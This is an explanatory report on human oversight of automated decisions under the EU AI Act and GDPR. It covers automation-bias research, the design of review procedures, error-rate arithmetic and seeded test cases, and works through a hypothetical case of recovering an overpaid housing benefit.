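| Required by Article 14(4) | At the credit bank |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The officer knows that the model has little data on self-employed people, and notices if scores suddenly drop |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to accept a score even when it is wrong |
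| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 44 is a prediction about a group of similar borrowers |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation | She can lend to an applicant who scores 44 |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | She can halt the automatic refusals if the credit bureau sends corrupted data |

The power to stop the system is of little use without a plan for handling applications while it is off. If the bank has nobody to process 1,000 applications by hand, an officer who halts the system leaves the applicants waiting, and her manager will probably press her to restart it. The bank should decide in advance who may halt the system and which applications staff will handle first.

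The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank, as deployer, to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often assume that an organisation chart proves this. A chart may show who is responsible, but not whether that person has had any training or has time to read the files.

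The bank must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier or distributor and the authorities. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. It must keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short, since an applicant refused in January might not go to court until September.

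Companies originally had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended this duty so that they only have to take measures to support its development. The stricter duty for people who oversee high-risk systems is unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that would help providers comply were late. A bank that puts off designing its review must still comply with Article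 22 of the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive in the meantime.

### Supervising a system and deciding a case

Article 14 requires people to be able to supervise the system, but it does not require them to approve each result, apart from the two-person rule for face matches. A technician who watches a dashboard, investigates unusual patterns and can halt the software might satisfy Article 14 even if the bank sends 600 refusals that nobody has read. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, all 600 would still be solely automated decisions.

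If an officer carefully decides every case, those decisions fall outside Article 22, but the system remains high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* explains that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. The guidelines treat oversight as a requirement for every high-risk system.

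An officer who decides cases needs the applicant's file, while a supervisor needs figures across many cases, because some faults can't be seen in any single one. For example, if the model scores women three points too low, a woman's refusal with a score of 48 looks like any other refusal. In a small organisation, one person can do both jobs but needs separate time for each.

### Automation bias in the AI Act

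Automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning.

The Act tries to counter automation bias by making reviewers aware of it, and it requires the provider to enable that awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this does not match the causes. The bias occurs among the deployer's staff, and psychological research traces it to motivation and working conditions as well as system design. The provider can put a warning about over-reliance on the screen, but it cannot stop the bank from giving each officer 80 files a day. The bank's duty to provide training and support partly fills this gap, but Article 26 does not mention automation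 bias.

A duty to be aware of automation bias is also hard to enforce. An authority can check whether a warning exists, but an officer can read the warning and still defer to the score. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the harmonised standards, the technical specifications that providers can follow to show compliance, should refer to current research on how people work with AI. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly. Direct regulation would make more sense if regulators measured whether reviewers catch errors, because nobody can observe awareness.

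### What happens when people review software

Ben Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. All 41 are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that most of the research contradicts it.

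Much of his evidence concerns people who had full authority to disagree with the software. Police in London trusted a live facial-recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges frequently departed from risk scores, but their departures added errors and biases. They often detained defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

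*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment on whether human reviewers stop discrimination. About 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. They followed both systems equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although the professionals' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

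The participants made no real hires or loans, and some might have taken more care if they had. But the main result is still plausible, because even a careful reviewer who sees one candidate at a time cannot see that a system favours men. The pattern appears only across many candidates. Detecting it is a job for the supervisor, who can compare results by group. The experiment also suggests that repairing the system may reduce discrimination more than asking reviewers to resist it.

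Language models may make the problem worse because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

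Doctors who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients. It also had no group without training, so it cannot show how much the training helped, but it does show that altered advice still had a large effect on doctors after 20 hours of training.

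Some evidence is more favourable to human review. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. They could probably do so because they also had the caller's report and the family's records. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to outperform both.

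These results support giving reviewers the parts of a decision on which they have information the software lacks. A loan officer who has only the payment history the model used will probably make its predictions worse. She may improve the decision if she also knows that the applicant has recovered from the illness that caused the missed payments.

### The design choices in order

The designer first has to decide whether review happens before or after the decision takes effect. Reviewing beforehand prevents harm, and the law often requires it. Review afterwards lets the applicant respond to the reasons. A bank can combine the two by sending a proposed refusal and giving the applicant ten days to reply before an officer decides. This delays every refusal by ten days, which is acceptable for a loan for a new kitchen but may be too slow for someone whose car has broken down.

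The next choice is which cases the officer reads. At the credit bank, she reads the 400 applications that pass the filter and the 90 low-scoring ones with an explanation, but not the other 510 refusals. The bank could add a random tenth of these, or 51 files, which would take her about 13 hours at 15 minutes per file. If she finds five wrong refusals, the bank can estimate that about 50 of the 510 are wrong, although a sample this small is also compatible with 20 or 110. The sample helps few of the 510 applicants directly, but without it the bank would not know that the filter was refusing people wrongly.

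A third choice is whether the officer judges the case before seeing the software's output. Green considers judging first one of the more promising designs, and cites experiments in which it improved results. One of them, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, tested several ways of making people think before accepting advice, with 199 participants. These reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A bank that chooses its review screen by staff preference may therefore choose a less effective one.

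Having the officer judge before she sees the score takes longer, because she has to work through the whole file. It also produces useful data if the bank records both her first view and her final decision. Suppose the two differ in 60 cases, and a senior colleague reviews those cases without seeing the score or either of the officer's answers. If the colleague agrees with her first view in 45 of them, the score is misleading her. The bank can use this method on a sample of files if using it on all of them would take too long.

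The designer then decides what the officer sees. More information about the model does not always help. Explanations risk deepening automation bias, and Green cites a study in which a more transparent model made people worse at detecting its mistakes. Warnings that a prediction is uncertain also have limits. Sargeant and colleagues note that people struggle to interpret such information, and that a model's probabilities may be accurate for the whole population but wrong for a particular group. The model could then show high confidence in its predictions for the applicants on whom it is least accurate.

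The screen should therefore show the officer the evidence before the score and list any information the model did not use, such as the applicant's letter, so that she knows what to check herself. A chart of the ten factors that lowered the score mostly gives her reasons to agree with it. She may still need such a chart to explain a refusal, but she can open it after deciding.

The time allowed for review should depend on how long a careful review takes. At 15 minutes each, 490 files take about 122 hours. If the bank allows 60 hours, the officer has just over seven minutes per file and will have to skip something, usually the documents that take longest to read. Requiring a minimum time on screen does not solve this, because she can leave a file open without reading it. The bank should time a few careful reviews, staff accordingly, and send fewer files to review if it cannot pay for that many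 hours.

An officer's authority to override the score depends on the consequences she faces for doing so, as well as on her job description. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. Green lists this as a practice that still needs evaluation. It may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the score easier than overriding it. The bank can avoid this by requiring a short reason for every outcome and having supervisors check a sample of agreements as well as overrides.

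The last choice is how to record reasons. A menu with options such as "insufficient income" is quick to use and makes reasons easy to count, but officers can select an option without reading the file. A better record includes the fact that decided the case and the document that contains it, for example "lost her second job in March, payslip 3". Writing this takes about a minute, and an applicant or a court can check it.

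### How failed review shows in the records

| Sign in the records | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers almost never depart from the software | The software is almost always right | Insert test cases with known errors |
| Reviews take seconds | The cases are simple, or the officer read the file elsewhere | Check which documents she opened, and time a careful review |
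| Many cases have identical reasons | The cases really are alike | Compare the reasons with the facts in a sample of files |
| Decisions change only on appeal | Applicants supply new evidence when they appeal | Check whether the decisive fact was already in the file |

Several signs that human review is failing are stronger evidence than one. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per refusal was enough on its own, but most records are less clear. Reversals on appeal are especially useful because they let an organisation compare two reviews of the same case. Suppose a bank's officers changed none of 600 proposed refusals, and a different team then reversed 12 of the 30 that applicants appealed. If the team reversed nine of the 12 because of a letter that was in the file from the start, the first review failed, but if it reversed all 12 because of documents that arrived later, the bank needs an application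 form that asks for those documents more clearly.

### Why a low departure rate proves nothing alone

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong, and three reviewers each check all of them.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Departure rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 0% | 40 |
| Reads carefully | 32 | 6 | 3.8% | 14 |
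| Reads but overrates her own judgement | 32 | 96 | 12.8% | 104 |

The third reviewer overrides the software most often and makes the results worse than no review. A regulator who measured independence by override rate would rank her first. If the software made only four mistakes in 1,000 cases, even a perfect reviewer would override it in 0.4% of them.

Review reduces the number of errors only if

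e × d > (1 − e) × f

where e is the software's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of its correct recommendations that she overturns. With an error rate of 4% and a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors, f has to be below about 3.3%. The more accurate the software becomes, the harder this condition is to meet. The formula counts all errors equally, so a bank that considers a wrong refusal worse than a wrong approval has to weight them.

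The bank cannot calculate d and f from its ordinary records, because it does not know which recommendations were wrong. Seeded test cases solve part of this problem. The bank writes 100 fictional applications, attaches a wrong recommendation to 50 and a correct one to the other 50, and mixes them into the officer's normal work over several months. If she catches 40 of the 50 errors, her detection rate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%. The test needs the 50 correct recommendations because an officer who rejected everything would also catch every error.

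Airport security uses the same idea by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. Seeding errors also helps because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Seeded errors keep reviewers used to finding something. But if the test contains far more errors than their real work, it may overstate how well they catch errors.

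The bank should tell officers that it uses test cases, but not which ones, and use the results mainly to improve the process. It also has to stop the fictional files before they reach the credit bureau. Test cases work well for checking facts and clear rules, such as whether the software misread a payslip. They work badly for hardship, where the test's author may simply disagree with the officer. For those cases, the bank can have two officers decide separately and then discuss their differences.

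### Whether better review is enough

The findings on judging first and the experience in Allegheny County suggest that improving the review can work, and the bank controls most of the conditions. But the trial with doctors showed that training alone leaves much of the bias in place, and even a careful officer cannot see discrimination in a single file. Better review is therefore useful at steps where the officer has additional facts, such as a disputed debt or an illness, but it is a poor way to check whether the score itself is sound.

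Green argues that oversight requirements can do harm even when everyone follows them. They reassure politicians and the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and they shift blame from the leaders who bought it to the staff who operate it. For example, Austria's employment service praised its model's objectivity and precision but told critics it was only a "second opinion". After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief blamed poor investigative work instead of the software. Green says an authority should repair or stop using a system that it does not trust without frequent overrides.

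This argument is strong where the reviewer's task is to correct the software's predictions, but weaker where the software handles one part of the decision and a person handles another. The credit bank's model may predict repayment well but be unable to judge hardship. That justifies having an officer judge hardship, but not scrapping the model. Green would reply that people give too much weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises. The bank can reduce that risk by having the officer decide on hardship without seeing the score.

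### Requiring proof before deployment

Green proposes that before a public agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. This puts the burden of proof on the people who chose the system and have the power to change it.

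The main difficulty is that good evidence takes a lot of work to gather. Suppose officers working alone make errors in 10% of cases, and the bank hopes the software will reduce this to 7%. A trial would need about 1,350 applications in each group, or 2,700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and somebody would have to establish the right answer for each one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes a similar dilemma under the AI Act, where checklists take few resources but may not show whether oversight works, and realistic tests take many.

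A supplier with 50 customers could run such a trial once, although the result may not hold for a bank whose officers have half as much time. Small deployers could begin with seeded cases and a few weeks in which the software makes recommendations that nobody acts on. Critics could fairly add that agencies rarely prove the quality of their existing human decisions, so a strict rule might protect a bad manual process from a better automated one. The trial should therefore measure both the manual and the automated process. Proof before deployment makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse or that affect thousands of people, where the harm from a mistake far outweighs the expense of the trial.

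### Automating fully and relying on appeals

The opposite response is to remove the routine reviewer and give people a strong right of appeal. This avoids pretending that somebody has considered each case and saves most of the work. Reviewing 1,000 decisions at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, while hearing 50 appeals at the same rate takes 12.5 hours. Appeals also bring in new facts from the person who knows them best.

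An appeal process depends on how many of the people who received wrong decisions appeal. Take the 40 wrong decisions in the earlier table and assume that all are refusals. If 5% of those applicants appeal and the appeal team corrects every mistake, two people get their loans and 38 wrong refusals remain. To match the careful reviewer, who left 14 wrong decisions, 26 of the 40 applicants (65%) would have to appeal. According to the complaint in the UnitedHealth case, a far smaller share of patients appealed.

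Clear reasons and an easy way to object can raise the rate, but mainly when the applicant can recognise the mistake. They do little against a biased model, because a woman whose score is three points too low has no way of knowing. Full automation still needs a legal ground in the EU, and some sector rules prohibit it even when applicants can appeal.

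## A worked analysis of a decision to recover overpaid benefit

This case and its statute are hypothetical. Nora lives in an EU state and receives a housing benefit of 400 euros a month. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each euro of net income above 1,500 euros. In March she takes on extra hours and her net income rises to 1,740 euros, but the authority keeps paying her 400 euros until the end of August. It should have paid 280, so over six months it overpaid her by 720 euros. In Ireland, the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Recovery of welfare overpayments* puts the total outstanding debt from welfare overpayments at 495 million euros at the end of 2022.

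The fictional Benefits Act lets software issue a decision without an official only where the authority has no discretion. It also gives people the right to be heard before recovery and to have a human review the decision. The Act is the authority's only realistic ground for full automation under Article 22 of the GDPR, because Nora has no contract with the authority and can hardly refuse consent freely.

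### The five parts

| Part | Wording of the Act | Type of judgement | Effect on Nora | May software complete it? | Human step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the overpayment | "benefit paid above the entitlement for that month" | Finding of fact | Reopens an award she relied on | Yes | Resolve disputed or missing income data |
| Calculate it | "50 cents for each euro of net income above 1,500 euros" | Calculation | Fixes the debt at 720 euros | Yes | Approve and test the formula beforehand |
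| Decide fault | "shall not recover" if the authority caused the overpayment and the person "could not reasonably have been expected to notice" | Finding of fact, then evaluative standard | Determines whether she has to repay | The wording allows it, but the recovery decision as a whole needs an official | Read her reply and the contact records, then decide |
| Consider hardship | "may waive all or part of the debt if recovery would cause hardship" | Evaluative standard, then discretion | Can reduce or cancel the debt | No | Assess the household's circumstances and decide |
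| Set repayments | "shall accept instalments of at least 5% of the debt a month and may accept less" | Calculation from 5% upwards; discretion below | Reduces her monthly budget | Only to accept 5% or more | Decide on lower offers |

The Irish procedure has two stages. According to a ministerial answer in Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2015), an officer first revises the person's entitlement and tells her she has a right to a review or an appeal. The department considers recovery only once she has appealed or chosen not to. FLAC (2015), an Irish legal-advice organisation, says a person who agrees to repay must then get a chance to comment on the amount and method.

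Nora's authority can divide its work in the same way. Software can issue the overpayment decision, which covers the first two rows. An official has to make the recovery decision, because it includes deciding whether to waive the debt.

The second row is a calculation only because the invented Act adjusts the benefit from the month in which income changes. In Ireland, the Department of Social Protection's *Operational Guidelines* note that officers have the power to decide when a revised decision takes effect. If Nora's authority could choose May instead of March, her debt would fall from 720 to 480 euros. The authority also needs her income for each month rather than an annual average, because averaging annual income was the central mistake in Robodebt.

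### Fault

The test for fault in Nora's case resembles one in the Irish Statute Book's *Social Welfare (Recovery of Overpayments) Regulations 2005* (2005). A later Irish version, described in the Ombudsman's *Fair Recovery* (2019), gives the department discretion to reduce or cancel the debt. Nora's Act is stricter because it bars the authority from recovering anything if both conditions are met.

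Nora's case file contains no report of the extra income because the call centre stored its note of her 4 March phone call in another system. Software that treated the missing report as her fault would be wrong. An official who finds the note still has to decide whether she should have noticed that her payment stayed the same. She could probably have worked out that 400 euros was too much if her award letter explained the 50-cent rule, but probably not if the letter gave only the total or the person who took her call told her the amount was correct.

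The recorded cause of an overpayment is a poor substitute for this assessment. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Raising social welfare overpayments* describes how Ireland classifies overpayments into categories such as official error and suspected fraud. These categories are useful for statistics, but if Nora's overpayment were recorded as an unreported change, that would mean only that nobody had found her report.

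Fault is harder to program than the presumptions courts sometimes use make it seem. The social court in Munich held that someone who fails to report an important fact despite clear instructions is, as a rule, grossly negligent (SG München, 2022). Software can check whether the authority sent the instructions. But the presumption has exceptions, and the woman in that case had her own reasons for believing that her private pension did not count. An Irish minister likewise told the Oireachtas (2019) that the department assesses recovery after official error case by case.

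As with the German test, the Act's wording would let software decide fault, because "shall not recover" leaves no discretion. But if the authority included fault in the automated overpayment decision, Nora's right to be heard would mean little, since nobody would have looked for her phone call.

Some countries consider a person's conduct before there is any debt to collect. Under the general Finnish rule in Finlex's *Administrative law* (2003), an authority may correct a mistaken decision to a person's disadvantage only if she agrees, or if the error is obvious and her conduct caused it. For certain unlawful awards in Germany, Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Prüfschritte zur Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen begünstigenden VA nach § 45* (2009) tells staff to check whether the person acted unfairly and, if she did not, to weigh the public interest against hers. Under rules like these, Nora's authority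 would need an official even to issue the overpayment decision.

### Hardship and repayments

Even if the official decides that Nora should have noticed the overpayment, the authority may still waive the debt. With the corrected benefit, she has 2,020 euros a month. Her household's regular costs are 1,960 euros, including 140 euros for her son's speech therapy, which leaves her with 60 euros. A program that counted only incomes below 1,500 euros as hardship would refuse the waiver without taking these costs into account.

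A formula that subtracted her costs would be better, but it would still leave out many relevant factors. Law Centre NI's *Amendments to Discretionary Waiver Guidance* (2023) lists what officials in Northern Ireland should consider, including the household's finances, the family's health, how the overpayment arose, and whether the person relied on the money to their detriment. On that approach, an official who thinks Nora should have noticed the mistake can still take account of the authority's failure to act on her call. The same official should therefore decide both fault and hardship, using the whole file.

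The official also has to judge how serious the hardship is. According to Law Centre NI's *Overpayments In Social Security & The Discretionary Waiver* (2023), the department in Northern Ireland assumes that any recovery causes some hardship, so a person seeking a waiver has to show a significant impact. Repaying 720 euros would take all of Nora's spare money for a year, and the official has to decide whether that is significant enough. The cost of the therapy also reveals information about health, so the GDPR's stricter conditions for full automation apply as well.

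A legislature could delete the waiver to make automation easier, but human-rights law would still limit recovery. CPAG, a British anti-poverty charity, explains that under the European Court of Human Rights judgment in *Čakarević*, the right to property can sometimes prevent an authority from recovering an overpayment. The claimant in that case had received a formal decision and had no notice of the rule she failed to meet. Her health and poverty were also relevant.

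Repayment decisions are easier to divide between software and officials because the Act fixes a minimum of five per cent of the debt, which is 36 euros for Nora. Software can therefore accept an offer of 40 euros a month, but an official has to consider an offer of 20. Finland's Legal Register Centre's *Decisions on the use of automation* describes a similar arrangement for requests for more time to pay. Software decides requests that meet fixed conditions, such as compliance with earlier payment decisions, and an employee handles the rest.

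Automatic acceptance does not show that Nora can afford the instalments. She might offer 40 euros because she is afraid of the authority, then fall behind on her rent. The form should therefore ask about her costs and tell her that she can offer less.

### Four designs compared

Suppose the authority checks 10,000 cases a year. Software closes 6,000 without recovery, and the other 4,000 would end in recovery if nobody reviewed them. Of those, 200 (5%) would be wrong, meaning that an appeal body with all the facts would overturn them. Assume that careful review catches 90% of the errors in the cases it covers and quick review catches 50%.

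| Design | Staff hours a year | Errors corrected | Wrong recoveries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Quick review of all 4,000, 40 seconds each | 44 | 100 | 100 |
| Careful review of all 4,000, 20 minutes each | 1,333 | 180 | 20 |
| Careful review on request, 10% ask | 133 | 18 | 182 |

The last row assumes that people with wrong decisions are no more likely than anyone else to request a review. The 400 requests then include about 20 of the 200 wrong decisions, and the reviewers correct 18 of those.

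Careful review of every recovery would take one official about nine and a half months, at 140 hours a month. It takes 1,289 more hours than quick review and prevents 80 more wrong recoveries, which is about 16 hours for each additional error prevented. At 40 euros an hour, preventing each one costs 644 euros, which is less than Nora's debt. The authority's budget is a poor guide to whether careful review is worthwhile, because it leaves out what claimants lose through wrong recoveries.

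The assumed detection rates matter as much as the hours. Evidence on human reviewers suggests that 50% is a high estimate for quick review, since 40 seconds may be enough to spot a duplicate entry but not to search call records. The 90% rate for careful review depends on officials seeing evidence the software did not use.

Now vary the share of wrongly treated people who ask for review, and call it *a*. The number of wrong recoveries left is

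200 − 180*a*

If 30% of people with a wrong decision ask for review, 146 errors remain. Review on request leaves fewer errors than quick review once *a*, the share of these people who ask, passes 100/180, or about 56%. At that point it takes about 164 hours if 10% of people with correct decisions still ask. It never leaves fewer errors than careful review of every case, because 20 would remain even if everyone with a wrong decision asked.

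In Finland, the social insurance institution, Kela, can automatically send students a proposed decision to recover overpaid student aid, which becomes final unless the student requests a review. In Kela's *Financial aid may be recovered from over 28,000 students* (2026), the average proposed repayment was 1,087 euros and the total was 30.7 million euros. Kela advised students who had started or finished their studies in 2024 to request a review, because income earned before or after their studies might reduce or cancel the debt. According to Kela's *Income check*, students can request a review by phone or message, with no formal requirements.

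Telling a particular group that its figures may be too high is an easy way to raise *a* without attracting many unnecessary requests. Asking those students for their dates of study and earnings before sending the proposal would be better still, so that people who miss the message don't end up with the wrong debt.

### Designs the Act rules out

Nora's Act rules out two of the four designs even if the software makes no mistakes. Nobody considers whether to waive a debt when there is no review, or when review happens only on request and the person does not ask. Raising *a* to 80% would reduce errors but would not make review only on request lawful. Finnish law treats Kela's procedure differently. Kela's *Opintotuen tulovalvonnan automaattiset päätösehdotukset* (2024) justifies the procedure on the basis that the cases need no case-by-case consideration.

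Under quick review, an official is named on every decision but cannot assess Nora's household budget in 40 seconds, so a court would probably find that the authority had not used its discretion. Careful review is lawful if the official has the information and the power to waive the debt.

The authority can reduce the hours by spending less time on simpler files. Suppose it asks everyone about fault and hardship, and 1,200 of the 4,000 people reply with facts that need assessment. At 20 minutes for each of these files and five minutes for each of the other 2,800, the work takes 633 hours. Some people will not reply because they are ill or do not understand the letter, so the official should check the five-minute files for signs of this and, if there are any, contact the person before deciding.

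Software can draft a decision for an official to check and finalise, as it sometimes does at PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office. Nora's authority should limit such drafts to the figures, because an official given a ready-made refusal to waive the debt would find it too easy to agree.

The authority could also let software grant some reviews. Finnish Customs may automatically accept a request that presents a new claim or new evidence, but officials make all adverse decisions. Under Nora's Act, software could correct her debt after her employer corrected her income figures, because doing so involves no discretion.

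### The record

A court or regulator can check the analysis only if the authority has kept it. Finlex's *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (2023), a Finnish statute, is a useful model. It requires an authority to document its rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful. The documentation must explain how the procedure avoids discrimination, how the authority investigates the case and hears the person, and how it gives reasons. For at least five years after each decision, the authority must be able to show which rules applied and at which stages a person took part.

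The Finnish authority must also record errors and corrections, name the people responsible for quality, and publish its decision to start using the system. Kela still publishes these decisions. *Toimeentulotuen laskun automaattinen hylkääminen ja päätöksen antaminen* (2026) covers automatic refusals to pay for missed health-care appointments, which Kela has used since 1 June 2026.

Kela's three-page decision on student aid names the manager who approved the system and states that the cases need no individual consideration. The processing rules that would show whether this is true are in a separate document, so an outsider cannot check the legal analysis from the published decision alone. A court reviewing Nora's case would need the following records.

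| What the authority keeps | What a court or regulator can check |
|---|---|
| The table of parts, with the dated legal text, the reason for each label and the name of the person who approved it | Whether the authority overlooked a discretion |
| Each version of the rules, software and standard letters | How the software reached 720 euros and what Nora knew about the benefit |
| A log of each case, with the data used, Nora's reply, the documents opened, and the official's name and reasons | Whether anybody considered fault and hardship |
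| The assumptions behind the chosen design, with later measurements | Whether review catches as many errors as the authority expected |
| Errors found, the people affected and the corrections made | Whether the authority helped others with the same problem |

Kela monitors quality mainly by having staff examine a random sample of automated decisions, and Nora's authority should do the same. The authority should keep individual records for as long as it can collect the debt or Nora can challenge it, which may be longer than five years.

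The authority should revisit the analysis after some changes, even if nobody has complained, such as an amendment or judgment that affects the wording in the table, a new source of income data, or a change to the software's rules. It should also do so if it cuts the time for each review, if appeal bodies start overturning more decisions, or if sampled errors exceed a limit it set in advance. Even a new award letter can matter, because people may no longer be able to notice an overpayment if the letter omits the 50-cent rule.

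Finnish authorities must make a new deployment decision when a change requires them to reassess the conditions for automation. Nora's authority should apply the same rule to software that only assists officials. If it introduced a language model to summarise claimants' replies, an official would still decide every recovery, but might refuse Nora a waiver because the summary left out the speech therapy.
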